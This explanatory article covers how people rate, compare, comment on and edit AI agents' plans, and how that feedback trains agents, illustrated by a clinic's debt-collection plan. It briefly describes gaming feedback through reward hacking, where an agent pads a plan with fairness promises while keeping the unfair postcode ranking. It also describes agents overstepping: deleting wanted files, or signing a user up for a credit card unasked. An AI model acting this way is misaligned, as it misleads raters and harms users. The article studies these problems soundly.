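# Human feedback on AI agents' plans: ratings, comments and the difficulty of judging whether a plan is effective and ethical

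## What is feedback on an agent's plan?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal someone has given it by taking a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, an email account or a database. Many agents can first write a plan, the sequence of steps they propose to take. Plan feedback is any reaction a person gives to that plan, such as scoring it, preferring it to another, commenting on it, rewriting part of it, approving it or rejecting it. The person giving feedback, called the rater, may be the user who set the goal or a worker whom a developer pays to judge plans.

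Plans matter more as agents get access to more things. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that buy groceries, book flights and run code, and argues that an agent should get permission before any action that uses up resources, cannot be reversed or might go against the user's wishes. In one example, an agent clears space on a server by deleting files nobody has opened for a while, including project documents that the user had meant to look through first. If the agent had shown the user a short plan beforehand, the user would have had a chance to save them.

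### A dental clinic and its overdue bills

Suppose a dental clinic asks an agent to recover payments that are more than sixty days late. The agent can read the billing system and send letters and emails in the clinic's name. It comes back with this plan:

1. List every account more than sixty days overdue, with the patient's name, address and balance.
2. Rank the patients by how likely they are to pay, inferred from their postcode.
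3. Send the top half of the ranking a friendly reminder with an offer to pay in instalments, and the bottom half a final notice with a seven-day deadline.
4. After two weeks, give the receptionist a list of patients to telephone.
5. After thirty days, pass the accounts still unpaid to a debt-collection agency and report the total recovered.

Most of this is routine office work, but in step two the agent uses a patient's address to decide whether to send the kind letter or the harsh one. The clinic's manager reads the plan. The table lists the main forms her feedback could take and what the agent would still have to guess after each.

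| Form of feedback | What the manager might do | What the agent still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Rating: a number or grade for one plan | Gives the plan 4 out of 5 | Which step cost it a point, and why |
| Pairwise comparison: a choice of the better of two plans | Prefers a second plan that sends everyone the same reminder | Whether the preferred plan is good or only less bad |
| Comment: free text on what is right or wrong, or what to change | Writes: "Don't use postcodes in step two. We'd be treating people on poorer streets as bad payers whatever their record with us." | What to rank by instead |
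| Edit: a change to the plan's own text | Rewrites step two as "Rank patients by days overdue, longest first" | Why the postcode had to go |
| Approval: consent to the plan or to a step | Clicks "approve" | Whether she read step two |
| Rejection: refusal of the plan or a step | Clicks "reject" | What she would accept |

(Researchers who train agents also use "approval" for a score of how good a plan or action seems to the rater. The context usually makes clear which is meant.)

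The edit is in one way the most exact of these, since it gives the agent the very words to follow, but it also changes who gets which letter in step three. The top half of the new list holds the patients who have owed money longest, so they now get the friendly letter and the instalments, while someone a few days past the limit gets the final notice. The manager almost certainly did not want that. Liu, Lo and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, note that the steps of a long plan may depend on one another, so slight deviations in a few of them can change the overall success rate considerably. A better agent would revise step three as well, or ask the manager, instead of taking the edit literally and carrying out a muddled plan.

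### Why look at the plan rather than the actions or the result?

A person can also give feedback on single actions, or wait and judge the finished result. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes both plan approval and action approval in one browser extension. With manual approval on, the extension's classic side panel shows a plan listing the websites the agent will use and its approach. Once the user approves, the agent works on its own within those limits, though it still asks before sensitive actions such as downloading a file. The panel for Anthropic's Cowork product shows no plan. The agent may ask a question or two, then requests permission before each action.

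If the clinic's manager approved each action separately, she would see a harmless request to read the billing records, then requests to send one patient a final notice and another an instalment offer. A clinic sends letters like these every week, so she could approve them all without learning that the agent had sorted the patients by postcode. She would also see what a plan leaves out, such as the actual wording and tone of each letter and the amount it demands, and she could refuse a bad letter before it went out. Action feedback is therefore good for catching a wrong figure or a rude sentence, but it can easily miss a bad rule behind a hundred letters that each look acceptable.

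The great advantage of feedback on the result is that nobody has to predict anything. After thirty days the clinic knows how much money came in. By then, however, the letters have gone out and the agency has the accounts. The total also doesn't show how the agent recovered the money. Bansal and colleagues treat whether the goal was achieved and whether there were side effects as two separate things that an agent has to communicate. In their example, an agent books a flight and also signs the user up for a credit card to get a better deal. A user who checks only the flight will be satisfied without knowing about the card. One plan's result also doesn't show how a different plan would have done. To judge whether £9,000 is a good result, the clinic would need to know how much a plain reminder to everybody would have brought in.

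A person reviewing the plan can see the whole scheme and still stop it before anyone gets hurt. But the manager has to estimate how many patients will pay when they get a final notice, how many will change dentist, and how many will be frightened by a debt they cannot meet. Some relevant facts are also missing from the plan. Bansal and colleagues describe a shopping agent whose plan to compare prices at several stores looks sound, but the cheapest store turns out not to ship until next month, which a reviewer could not have learned from reading the plan.

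The rater's feedback also depends on how the agent words its plan. If step two had read "rank patients by likelihood of paying", with no mention of postcodes, the manager would have had nothing to object to.

### The review loop

Software designers have a name for the practice of showing a plan and revising it until a person is content. Liu and colleagues call it "human reflection", one of eighteen recurring designs for agents that they collected from a review of 57 studies and from practitioners' material. It runs as follows:

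1. The user gives the agent a goal and any constraints.
2. The agent writes a plan made of intermediate steps.
3. The user sees the plan together with a log of the reasoning behind it. Alternatively, the agent sends both to other human experts, who check the plan's "feasibility and usefulness".
4. The user or expert comments on which steps the agent should update or replace.
5. The agent revises the plan and presents it again, and the cycle repeats until the reviewer approves.

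The catalogue lists human feedback alongside "self-reflection", in which the agent checks its own plan, and "cross-reflection", in which a different agent or model checks it. Both take less human time. The case for a human reviewer is that only people can supply their own preferences, and that a user can contest a plan before it does damage. Liu and colleagues also warn that repeated rounds add overhead, that the reviewer's comments may be vague, and that a reviewer with a skewed picture of the world may pass it on to the agent.

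The catalogue describes a design and does not measure whether the loop improves plans. The uses it cites also match the loop only loosely; one is a robot that uses human feedback to recognise objects. The phrase "feasibility and usefulness" is about whether a plan will work. Liu and colleagues do mention fairness as something feedback can improve, but only users and the experts they consult can object to a plan, not the clinic's patients.

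Commercial products follow the pattern fairly closely. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, describes a "plan mode" in which the agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan, but does not edit the user's source code. The user can approve the plan and let the agent proceed with few further prompts, approve it but review every edit, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The user can also rewrite the plan in a text editor. Edits to the source code are blocked until the user approves the plan, except in sessions where the user has made it possible to bypass permissions.

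xAI's *Plan Mode*, which the company last updated in July 2026, offers a similar set of choices for its own coding agent and adds comments on a selected line or range of the plan. Its documentation is frank about a gap. Before approval the software rejects the agent's editing tools, but it does not apply the same block to the command line, and a command can still write to a file. "Nothing happens until you approve" is therefore only roughly true, and a user who relies on it should find out what the block covers.

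The pattern has also spread beyond code. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* describes a tool that searches many sources and writes a report. The tool proposes a research plan, which the user can review and modify before the research starts. Google's coding platform Antigravity instead lets users comment on an implementation plan much as they would on a shared document, and the agent takes in the comments without stopping work. This is convenient, but commenting on work already under way does not replace an approval that the agent has to wait for.

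The commercial argument for reviewing a plan first is mostly that it saves effort. JetBrains, which makes the coding agent Junie, points out that adjusting a plan is much faster than reverting code that does not match what the user intended. The case for review is stronger when an action cannot be undone, as when the clinic sends a final notice.

### Fixing this plan and teaching the agent to plan

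A comment can correct one plan without changing how the agent makes later ones. Suppose the agent drops the postcodes in response to the manager's comment. The next month, the clinic asks the same agent to fill empty appointments, and it proposes telephoning patients from the wealthier districts first.

Bansal and colleagues list "What should the agent do differently next time?" as a separate communication problem from stating a goal or approving a plan. An agent can store a lesson in a memory that it consults later, or a developer can retrain the underlying model. Either way, the lesson needs the right scope. "Don't use postcodes in step two" is enough to repair the current plan, but future plans need a broader lesson, perhaps that the agent should not guess what people can pay from where they live. The lesson should not be so broad that the agent refuses to use a postcode to address an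 envelope. The agent or its developer decides how far to generalise, and the manager may never learn what they decided.

Developers who use feedback to train agents on a large scale commonly rely on a two-part scheme, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes in general form.

A reward model predicts the score a person would give. Developers train it on human judgements, often pairwise comparisons, and use it in place of a human rater because training the agent takes far more attempts than anyone could score by hand.

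Reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the agent. The agent tries something, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward over time. If the attempts are plans, the agent gradually learns to write plans that the reward model scores highly.

The weak point is reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score through behaviour the designer did not want. Leike and colleagues reproduce an experiment with Atari video games in which researchers froze a trained reward model and then trained a new agent against it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real score in the game fell sharply. A clinic's agent could do something similar. If raters tend to give higher ratings to plans that promise to treat patients fairly, the agent can improve its rating by adding the promise without changing the postcode ranking.

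Leike and colleagues base their proposal partly on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. That is plausible for a finished meal or a game of Go, but someone who rates a plan has no outcome to judge, so the assumption supports plan feedback less than it may seem to. But they also want people to be able to warn an agent off bad outcomes before they happen, and suggest that the warnings might best be given in ordinary language at an abstract level. They also propose splitting an agent into a part that writes a readable plan and a part that executes it, with an optional sign-off by the user in between. Feedback on a plan can serve as both a warning and a sign-off, if people can predict well enough what the plan will do.

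### Will it work, and is it right?

A rater judges how effective a plan is and whether it is ethically acceptable. A plan is effective to the extent that carrying it out would achieve the stated goal. It is ethically acceptable if its aims, its means and its effects on everyone concerned are morally permissible.

The same person can be good at judging whether a plan will work and bad at judging whether it is ethical, or the reverse, because the two judgments draw on different knowledge. A manager who has chased unpaid bills for ten years may know that most late payers have simply lost the invoice, and that a reminder sent just after payday works better than any threat. She can therefore predict fairly well whether a plan will work. She may still miss the ethical problem in step two, because "likelihood of paying" sounds like arithmetic and the patients who would suffer from it are not present.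 A debt adviser from a local charity might spot the problem in seconds but not know how many people pay after a phone call.

The manager is also more likely to discover a mistake about the plan's effectiveness than one about its ethics. If she overestimates what the letters will bring in, she will see the shortfall in the clinic's bank account within weeks. If she approves an unfair ranking, she probably won't find out, because the patient with the final notice doesn't know that somebody two streets away, with the same debt and a different postcode, was offered instalments, and so has no reason to complain.

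Whether a plan is effective can affect whether it is ethical. If postcodes don't predict who pays, step two treats some patients worse for no gain, and even a rater who would have accepted that for the money no longer has a reason to. But a single rating combines the two judgments. The manager's 4 out of 5 might mean a strong plan with one unfair step, or a decent plan that will be slow to bring in money, and a reward model can't learn which from the number alone.

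## How do ratings and comments change the way an agent plans?

A developer can train directly on a rating such as the manager's 4 out of 5, because it is already a number. If raters only pick the better of two plans, the developer has to work out a score for each plan from thousands of these choices.

### From choices to scores

Most developers do this with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It assumes that every plan has a score, r, and that the probability of a rater preferring plan A to plan B depends only on the gap between their scores:

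P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Suppose plan A scores 1.2 and plan B scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, and 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)) is about 0.69, so a rater should pick plan A about 69 times in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives 95. Scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would also give 69, because the gap is the same. A plan's score therefore measures only how it compares with other plans, not whether it is any good.

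The scores are unknown at the start, so a reward model has to learn them. This is usually a language model adapted to output a number, and training adjusts it until its scores make the raters' actual choices probable. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) give the standard penalty for each comparison, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model gave plan A a probability of 0.69 and the manager picks it, the penalty is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If she picks plan B, the penalty is −ln 0.31, or 1.17, and training shifts the two scores more. The paper leaves out pairs that the rater calls equal, because this penalty cannot use them. For ratings, it rescales each number to lie between 0 and 1 (4 out of 5 might become 0.75) and uses the squared difference between the result and the model's prediction as the penalty.

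Developers can get many comparisons from a single ranking. Shi (2026) describes in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* how raters for InstructGPT, the model behind the first ChatGPT, ranked four to nine answers to the same request. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons.

### From scores to a different planner

The simplest way to use a reward model is to leave the agent as it is, have it write a batch of plans, and show the user only the highest-scoring one. This works, but the agent has to write the whole batch every time and never gets better at planning.

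Reinforcement learning changes the agent itself. Suppose the agent writes two plans for the clinic's overdue bills, and the reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The average is 0.8, so the first plan is 0.4 above average and the second is 0.4 below. The training algorithm makes the word choices that led to the first plan slightly more likely and those that led to the second slightly less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, partly to keep the plans readable and partly because the reward model's scores are least reliable for plans unlike any that people have judged.

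Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It uses the agent's own probabilities as scores:

score of a plan = β × log(probability under the current agent / probability under the original agent)

The developer puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the agent directly on the raters' choices. At the start, the current and original agents are identical, so every plan scores zero and the formula gives 0.5 for any pair. If the manager preferred plan A, training raises A's probability relative to B's. The constant β sets how much these probabilities must change to produce a given gap in scores. With a common setting of 0.1, a gap of 0.8 requires the probability of plan A relative to plan B to rise about 3,000-fold. A plan of 400 words involves 400 choices, so raising the probability of each by only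 2% comes close to that figure.

The method is simpler and takes less computing, since there is only one model to train and it learns from a fixed set of pairs. But in its basic form, the agent writes no new plans during training. If none of the pairs includes a plan that sorts patients by postcode, the training does nothing to discourage such a plan. A reward model could at least score that plan if the agent came up with it, though the score would be a guess. Either way, the agent learns to write plans that people prefer, which may not be the plans that work best.

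### Which step earned the score?

A single score for a five-step plan creates the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which parts of a long piece of behaviour deserve credit or blame for its score.

Suppose the manager's private scores for the five steps in the postcode plan are 0.3, −0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. They add up to 1.2, so she usually prefers the plan to a rival that totals 0.4. Training then makes all of the preferred plan's text more probable, including step two, which she dislikes.

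If the plans vary enough, a reward model can learn how individual features affect whole-plan ratings. For example, if some plans sort by postcode and others don't, and their other features vary independently, the postcode plans will lose a little more often and the model can learn from that. But it can't separate the effects of two features that always appear together. If the agent offers instalments only in plans that also sort by postcode, raters who like instalments will raise the score of both features, and collecting more whole-plan ratings won't help.

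The manager could instead rate each step. If step two gets a 1 and the others get 4s and 5s, a single plan is enough to identify the faulty step. But this requires five judgements instead of one, and Bansal, Dang and Grover describe such fine-grained feedback as difficult and expensive to collect.

The merit of a step also depends partly on the other steps. Step three sends the friendly letter to the top half of the list, which is reasonable if step two put the patients in most difficulty first, but unpleasant if it put the best postcodes first. Someone rating step three by itself has to decide whether to mark it down for a fault in step two. A plan can also have five good steps but lack a sixth, such as checking whether a patient disputes the bill. Ratings of individual steps can't record that omission, but someone scoring the whole plan can take a point off for it. An overall score, with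 the option to flag a step that stands out, probably provides most of the benefit of rating every step with less work.

### Ratings and comparisons can disagree

People may express different preferences when they score plans than when they compare them. Bansal, Dang and Grover found this kind of difference with answers written by a small language model, Alpaca-7B. People rated the answers from 1 to 7, and people also compared them in pairs. The researchers turned each pair of ratings into a choice (a 5 beats a 4, and two 5s make a tie) and checked whether it matched the direct comparison. Across 500 human comparisons, it matched only 40.6% of the time.

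Most of the mismatches involve a tie, which makes the disagreement less alarming than it sounds. In 27.5% of cases the ratings tied but the comparison produced a winner, and in 17.5% the comparison tied but the ratings produced a winner. The two methods picked different winners in only 14.2% of cases, but that is about a third of the cases where both picked a winner.

Some of this disagreement may come from differences of opinion between people, since the researchers collected the two kinds of feedback independently and in one example mention separate "annotators responsible for rankings". Better evidence that the same rater can give conflicting answers comes from a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, which gave both kinds of feedback on 42,000 pairs. Its ratings and comparisons didn't match in 58% of the pairs, again mostly because of ties, with reversals in about 9%.

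People seem to look for different things when they compare answers than when they rate them. In the example, those who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while those who rated them marked the denser one down for being dense and for not following the instructions. A manager comparing two payment plans might likewise choose the one with the better telephone step, then rate it low when she reads it alone and thinks about the postcodes.

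Whether people were asked for ratings or comparisons also affected which training method looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people judged the results by comparison, the comparison-trained version gained 11.2 percentage points over the untrained model and the rating-trained version gained 5.3. When people judged by rating, the comparison-trained version gained 4.3 points and the rating-trained version gained 5.0. A developer who tests an agent with the same kind of question used to train it may therefore overestimate how much it improved. The study used short answers to everyday requests, and the effect could be larger or smaller for plans.

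### What a comment can teach

The agent or its developer can use the comment "Do not use postcodes" in four ways, and can interpret it too narrowly or too broadly in each.

| Use of the comment | Too narrow | Too wide |
|---|---|---|
| Revise the plan in the conversation | The agent ranks patients by street name or local house prices | It removes addresses altogether and can't post the letters |
| Infer a preference from the manager's edit | "Rank overdue accounts by days overdue" | "Deal with whoever has waited longest", even when someone else has a broken tooth |
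| Store a rule for later tasks | "No postcodes in debt letters", so next month it telephones the wealthier districts first | "Never use a patient's location", so it can't suggest the nearest branch |
| Train on the revised plan | The model avoids postcodes only in plans for collecting debts | The model stops ranking patients at all, even by medical urgency |

Giving a reason helps the agent avoid both kinds of mistake. The reason in the manager's original comment was about patients on poorer streets, so the agent has grounds to rule out house prices as well, but it can still address envelopes.

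### Revising the plan on the spot

When an agent revises its plan within a conversation, it writes the next version with the comment included in its input. The underlying model does not change.

In *AdaPlanBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how well ten language models revise plans in response to feedback, using 307 household tasks such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. In the main test, each task had about twenty hidden constraints on what was available (there is no iron in the house) and about twenty-two on what the user wanted (nothing that produces high heat). The model proposed a plan, other language models checked it, and a simulated user told the model which constraints it had broken. The model kept trying until it met every constraint, ran out of turns or stopped making progress. All the feedback came from software, though human annotators checked the quality scores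 and found them consistent with their own.

The simulated user named the violations directly, which comments rarely do in practice. Even so, the best model, GPT-5, ended with a good plan for only 67.75% of the tasks. Newer models may do better, but the mistakes are still informative. Across the ten models, agents repeated a kind of violation the user had already objected to about once every two tasks on average. For example, an agent might give up the iron because of the heat and then suggest a hair dryer.

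Following the comments was also not enough to make a plan good. Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint in 91% of tasks but produced a good plan in only 35%, because a good plan also had to score highly for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Effectiveness was the weakest of these across the ten models. A clinic plan with this weakness would avoid postcodes and threats but have little chance of recovering any money.

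Fixing one fault often brought back another. When the researchers told the models what was wrong with the quality of failed plans, accuracy rose by around 10%, but the share of plans that met all the constraints fell by roughly 20% for two proprietary models and 40% for two open ones. Reminding the models of every earlier objection improved compliance but raised accuracy by less than 3% for three of the four models that got the reminders. A manager who objects to the postcodes in the first draft and to the tone of the letters in the second should therefore check whether the problem with the postcodes has returned in the third.

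People often reject a plan and mention one thing, without explaining what is wrong. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?*, studied agents that have to learn from such responses, using 88 travel tasks and 87 shopping tasks. Each task began with a request that ruled out plans the user would have liked. To limit demands on the user's attention, the agent could ask questions or show plans at most ten times in total. It then had to rewrite the request's requirements, and a separate planner used the new ones to find a plan.

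The users were simulated. They accepted or rejected each plan and mentioned at most one aspect of it. If the plan broke a firm requirement, the user named that requirement. After a milder rejection, the user could name only something they had liked, which is not very useful. This is like the manager turning down the postcode plan and saying that the instalment offer was a nice touch.

An agent can infer too much from a traveller's acceptance of one plan. In one trip, a simulated traveller asked for restaurants that averaged at most two listed cuisines, but cared most about cheap meals. The traveller accepted a plan whose restaurants averaged three cuisines, and the agent concluded that three were fine in general. After further plans, the agent had raised the limit to four and the budget from $1,400 to $1,538. It never recorded that the traveller would accept more cuisines if the meals were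 cheap. Fewer than half of the plans that met its new requirements were acceptable.

In the travel tasks, the planner found an acceptable plan 12% of the time when it worked from the original request. Adding one correct trade-off raised this to 55%. Fourteen ready-made agent systems, free to interact as they liked, reached between 10% and 47%. About three quarters of their actions were questions to the user or their own checks, and only a tenth showed the user a plan. With the same model and allowance, an agent that showed plans one at a time reached an acceptable plan in 35% of tasks, compared with 22% for one that only asked questions. This difference is plausible because people often don't know what they would give up until they see an actual offer. But ready-made agents built on the same model, which mixed their methods, did about as well as the one that only showed plans.

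Zhang and colleagues checked their simulated users against people. Twenty participants each judged six trips for a traveller described to them, and 76% of their choices agreed with the simulation. However, the participants were choosing for someone else, and real users may change their minds as they see more options, which the simulated users could not do.

### Working out a preference from an edit

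A person who rewrites part of a plan usually doesn't explain why. In *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note that explicitly stated preferences are informative but scarce, so developers often try to infer preferences from what users do.

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) introduces CIPHER, an early system for this. After the user edits a text, CIPHER uses a language model to infer a preference that would explain the changes, and stores it with a numerical summary of the task. For the next task, it finds the most similar earlier tasks, combines their preferences, and adds the result to the agent's instructions.

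They tested CIPHER on summaries and emails, for 200 rounds each, with GPT-4 playing a user whose tastes depended on the kind of document. They measured how many units of text the user had to insert, delete or replace. In its best versions, CIPHER cut this number by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails compared with an agent that learned nothing. In a small check, seven people preferred its summaries to those of the best rival method in 73% of 15 pairs.

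On summaries, the rival methods that learned one preference and applied it everywhere increased total editing from about 48,000 units with no learning to about 58,000 and 65,000. A user who wants bullet points for an encyclopedia article doesn't want them in a story for children. On emails, the same methods reduced editing, so applying one preference everywhere doesn't always hurt.

CIPHER could explain the manager's edit to step two, "Rank patients by days overdue, longest first", as a dislike of postcodes, a liking for old debts or a wish for simpler rules, and the edit alone doesn't show which is right. Even with writing style, a simpler matter, the preference it inferred for summaries was closer to the correct one than to the four alternatives in only about half of the rounds. Because the system looks up similar tasks, it might also fail to retrieve the lesson when listing patients to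 telephone about empty appointments, a task that may not look much like a debt letter.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to how much it matters. If an edit is smaller than a set tolerance, CIPHER treats the user as satisfied and keeps the preference it already had. This makes sense for a stray comma, but replacing "postcode" with "days overdue" is also a tiny edit, and with a high tolerance the system would learn nothing from it.

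### Storing the lesson as a rule

In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) keep what the agent has learned as a short numbered list of rules in plain English. Their system, CLIPR, reads some example tasks, works out which preferences would affect them, asks the user about those, and then writes the rules. If its decisions later get unusually bad, it can ask another question and propose a change to the rules.

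One excerpt shows how a rule can differ from what the person said. A participant asked the agent to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, and CLIPR wrote "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch; morning is fine." For someone who eats lunch at noon, that rule starts two hours too early. The user can still see the rule and correct it, which is much harder when the agent's learning is stored in a model's weights.

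In the main tests, a language model played a user with fixed preferences. The agent had to choose from a list the action this user would want, such as which drink to bring. Averaged over four models, CLIPR chose correctly in 83% of kitchen tasks, 48% of tidying tasks and 67% of tasks that involved fetching objects. With no information about the user, the figures were 50%, 28% and 31%. Many of the rules also worked when a different model used them, occasionally better than that model's own rules, but the results varied with the task and the pair of models. A clinic that switched to a new agent might therefore be able to keep its rules.

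Thirty people then tried CLIPR on kitchen tasks. In situations like those it had asked about, CLIPR chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 61% for CIPHER. In unfamiliar situations, CLIPR scored 87% and CIPHER 81%. A third system, which asked open-ended questions and kept the whole conversation instead of writing rules, scored 85% in unfamiliar situations, so the rules had no clear advantage there. Nearly all participants agreed that the rules accurately represented their preferences.

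As a safeguard, CLIPR tests new rules on decisions the user has already judged, and keeps the old rules if the new ones do worse. In the clinic, this could catch a rule that is too broad, such as "never use a patient's address", which would fail on every letter the manager had been happy to send. It would miss a rule that is too narrow, such as "no postcodes in debt letters", because that rule gets all the past cases right. Even with this check, CLIPR accepted 8 of 33 proposed changes when a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers.

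All of these tests involved one choice from a list. In a five-step plan, the agent also has to notice that a rule applies. For example, it might miss that a rule about postcodes applies to the step "rank patients by likelihood of paying", because the step doesn't mention postcodes.

### Training on the revised plan

Once the agent has revised its plan, the developer can train on the revised version as an example to imitate, or on both versions as a comparison in which the revised one is preferred.

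The comparison largely avoids the credit assignment problem because the other four steps are the same in both plans. If the new step two is worth 0 to the manager instead of −0.6, the revised plan scores 1.8 against 1.2 for the original, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives it a 65% chance of being preferred. A comparison between two unrelated plans can't isolate the effect of a single step.

The model can still learn little from one pair about how broadly the lesson applies. To teach the broader lesson, the developer needs corrected plans for other jobs, such as filling appointments or deciding whom to offer a discount, as well as unchanged plans that use an address properly. Without the unchanged plans, the model may learn that any mention of where a patient lives is a mistake.

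Someone also has to check that the revised plan is better. If the developer trains on the manager's edit to step two, the agent drops the postcodes but also learns to send the friendly letter to whoever has owed money longest.

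## Can people tell which plan will work?

Developers who train an agent on people's choices often test it by collecting more choices, so they don't find out whether people choose the plans that work. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two plans would help them more, then measured how well people did with each.

### The Planorama experiment

The researchers built a website called Planorama, where 126 people answered 300 questions, half maths problems and half trivia. Each question took several steps to answer. For example, one trivia question asked how many stars are on the flag of the country where the spouse of the singer of "Wrecking Ball" is a citizen. For each question, one of four language models wrote two different plans, usually of about three steps, that listed what to work out without giving any answers.

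A typical round went like this:

1. The user saw the question and both plans, and picked the plan they thought would help them answer more accurately and quickly, or called it a tie.
2. The website gave them one of the two plans at random, whatever they had picked.
3. They followed it one step at a time, using a calculator for maths or a Wikipedia search for trivia.
4. The website recorded whether their first answer was right and how long they took, with a limit of three minutes.

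The study produced 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 executions of the 600 plans. The researchers also had a GPT-4o agent carry out every plan with similar tools, and used GPT-4o and six reward models to choose the better plan in each pair.

The plans seem to have been useful. People who rejected them and wrote their own were slower and less accurate, but they had chosen to do this, so they may have differed from the others in other ways.

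### Separating a good plan from a good solver

Nobody could try both plans for the same question, because they would know the answer after the first attempt. Different people therefore tried each plan, and a plan will look better than it is if the people who get it happen to be good at maths. Random assignment stops able people from choosing particular plans, but each plan had only about eight attempts, so one could still get a stronger group by luck.

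To correct for this, the researchers used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each exam question is and how able each pupil is from the same set of answers. In Planorama, the "exam question" is a question together with one of its plans. Every user has a skill, θ, and every question with its plan has a difficulty, β. The chance of a right answer is:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(θ − β)))

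This is the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry model, except that it compares a person's skill with a plan's difficulty instead of comparing two plans' scores. The extra number, γ, controls how sharply success depends on skill.

Suppose γ is 1. A strong user (skill 1.5) who gets the worse plan (difficulty 0.5) has a 73% chance of answering correctly. A weaker user (skill −0.5) who gets the better plan (difficulty −0.5) has a 50% chance. The worse plan would score higher on a simple average. The model can correct for this because it also uses both users' results on other questions.

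Speed also counts, but only for correct answers, because a long failed attempt could mean either that the plan was confusing or that the user was persistent. Both plans in a pair address the same question, so any difference in difficulty should come from the plans. The researchers call the easier plan more helpful. They reached the same conclusions using plain averages of accuracy and time, so the findings don't depend on this particular model.

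### Preferences hardly predicted results

The table shows how often each way of choosing between two plans picked the one that turned out to be more helpful. Guessing would give 50%, and ties count as half.

| Way of choosing | Helped users: maths | Helped users: trivia | Helped the agent: maths | Helped the agent: trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preference | 52.0% | 55.7% | 55.3% | 49.0% |
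| GPT-4o's preference | 58.7% | 56.3% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Six reward models (range) | 51.3–60.0% | 50.7–53.3% | 38.7–43.3% | 34.7–42.7% |
| Plan that helped the agent | 57.3% | 62.7% | – | – |

Every method tested for predicting which plan would help users more was right less than 63% of the time. The published figures imply that most users preferred the more helpful plan for 152 questions and the less helpful one for 129, with 19 ties. Excluding ties, the majority was right 54% of the time, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five.

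GPT-4o did slightly better than the users at picking plans that helped them, by ten maths questions out of 150 and one trivia question. Balepur and colleagues suggest that an outsider may judge with less bias than the person about to do the task. That may be true, but these differences are too small to show it.

Plans were assigned at random, and users were mostly about as accurate and fast with the plan they had picked as with the other one. This counts against the idea that each person knows what suits them but the differences disappear when everyone's votes are added up. Learning each user's personal taste in plans would therefore not have closed the gap between the plans users preferred and the plans that helped them.

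The reward models did worse than chance at predicting what helped the agent, so a developer choosing between two plans for this agent would have done better to take the one with the lower score. For trivia, length may be part of the reason, since the models that judged the plans favoured those with more steps, while the agent did better with fewer. In maths, none of the features the researchers measured explains the result.

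How much a plan helped people also poorly predicted how much it helped the agent. The same plan helped both more in 57.3% of maths pairs and 62.7% of trivia pairs. A rater who imagines carrying out the steps herself may therefore misjudge an agent's plan, even if she is right about what would work for her.

### What people noticed in the plans

The researchers measured five features of each plan: the number of steps, the words per step, how many words it shared with the question, how varied its vocabulary was and how readable it was. Together these explained about 12% of the variation in users' preferences for maths plans and 14% for trivia plans. They explained practically none of the variation in how helpful the maths plans were, and about 5% for the trivia plans.

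Users preferred shorter plans, and shorter trivia plans did help people more. For trivia, users also preferred plans that repeated words from the question, which may make a plan look relevant without making it more useful. But the five features left most of the variation in users' preferences unexplained, so these cues can be only part of the reason people chose badly. The same features explained much more of the variation in what GPT-4o and the reward models preferred, about 37% for maths and 58% for trivia.

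Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most users preferred the less helpful plan. In one, a basketball player scores 345 points in 15 games, averaging four free throws and five two-pointers per game, and the user has to work out how many three-pointers she averages. Most users preferred the plan that starts with the totals. It subtracts the free-throw and two-pointer points from 345, which leaves 135 points, or 45 three-pointers, and then divides by the number of games. The more helpful plan divides first to get 23 points per game, then subtracts 4 and 10, which leaves 9 points, or three three-pointers.

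Both plans are correct, but only 30% of people given the first plan answered correctly, compared with everyone given the second. The researchers suggest that people chose the familiar method, since teachers often advise adding up before dividing. The second plan also uses smaller numbers after its first step, which probably made mistakes less likely.

Another question was about the notable works of the film director Andrew Stanton. In one plan, users had to find his "major films", and in the other, his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second plan, perhaps because it sounds more specific and lively. Five of them typed that phrase into the search tool, which took them to the page for *John Carter*, the wrong film. Of the users who had this plan, 67% answered correctly, compared with 100% of those who had the other. Users would have had to guess how the search tool would respond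 to the wording to foresee this.

Someone checking the unhelpful plans for mistakes would often have found none. The researchers examined 100 failed attempts to follow the least helpful plans, some by users and some by the agent. In most of them, the steps were correct but the user or agent carried them out badly. For example, one step was to multiply the number of letters in "Jessica" by a price, and the user counted six letters instead of seven.

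One such step in the clinic's plan is "Give the receptionist a list of patients to telephone." This is a good instruction, but few people will answer if she calls in the middle of the working day.

### How far the result reaches

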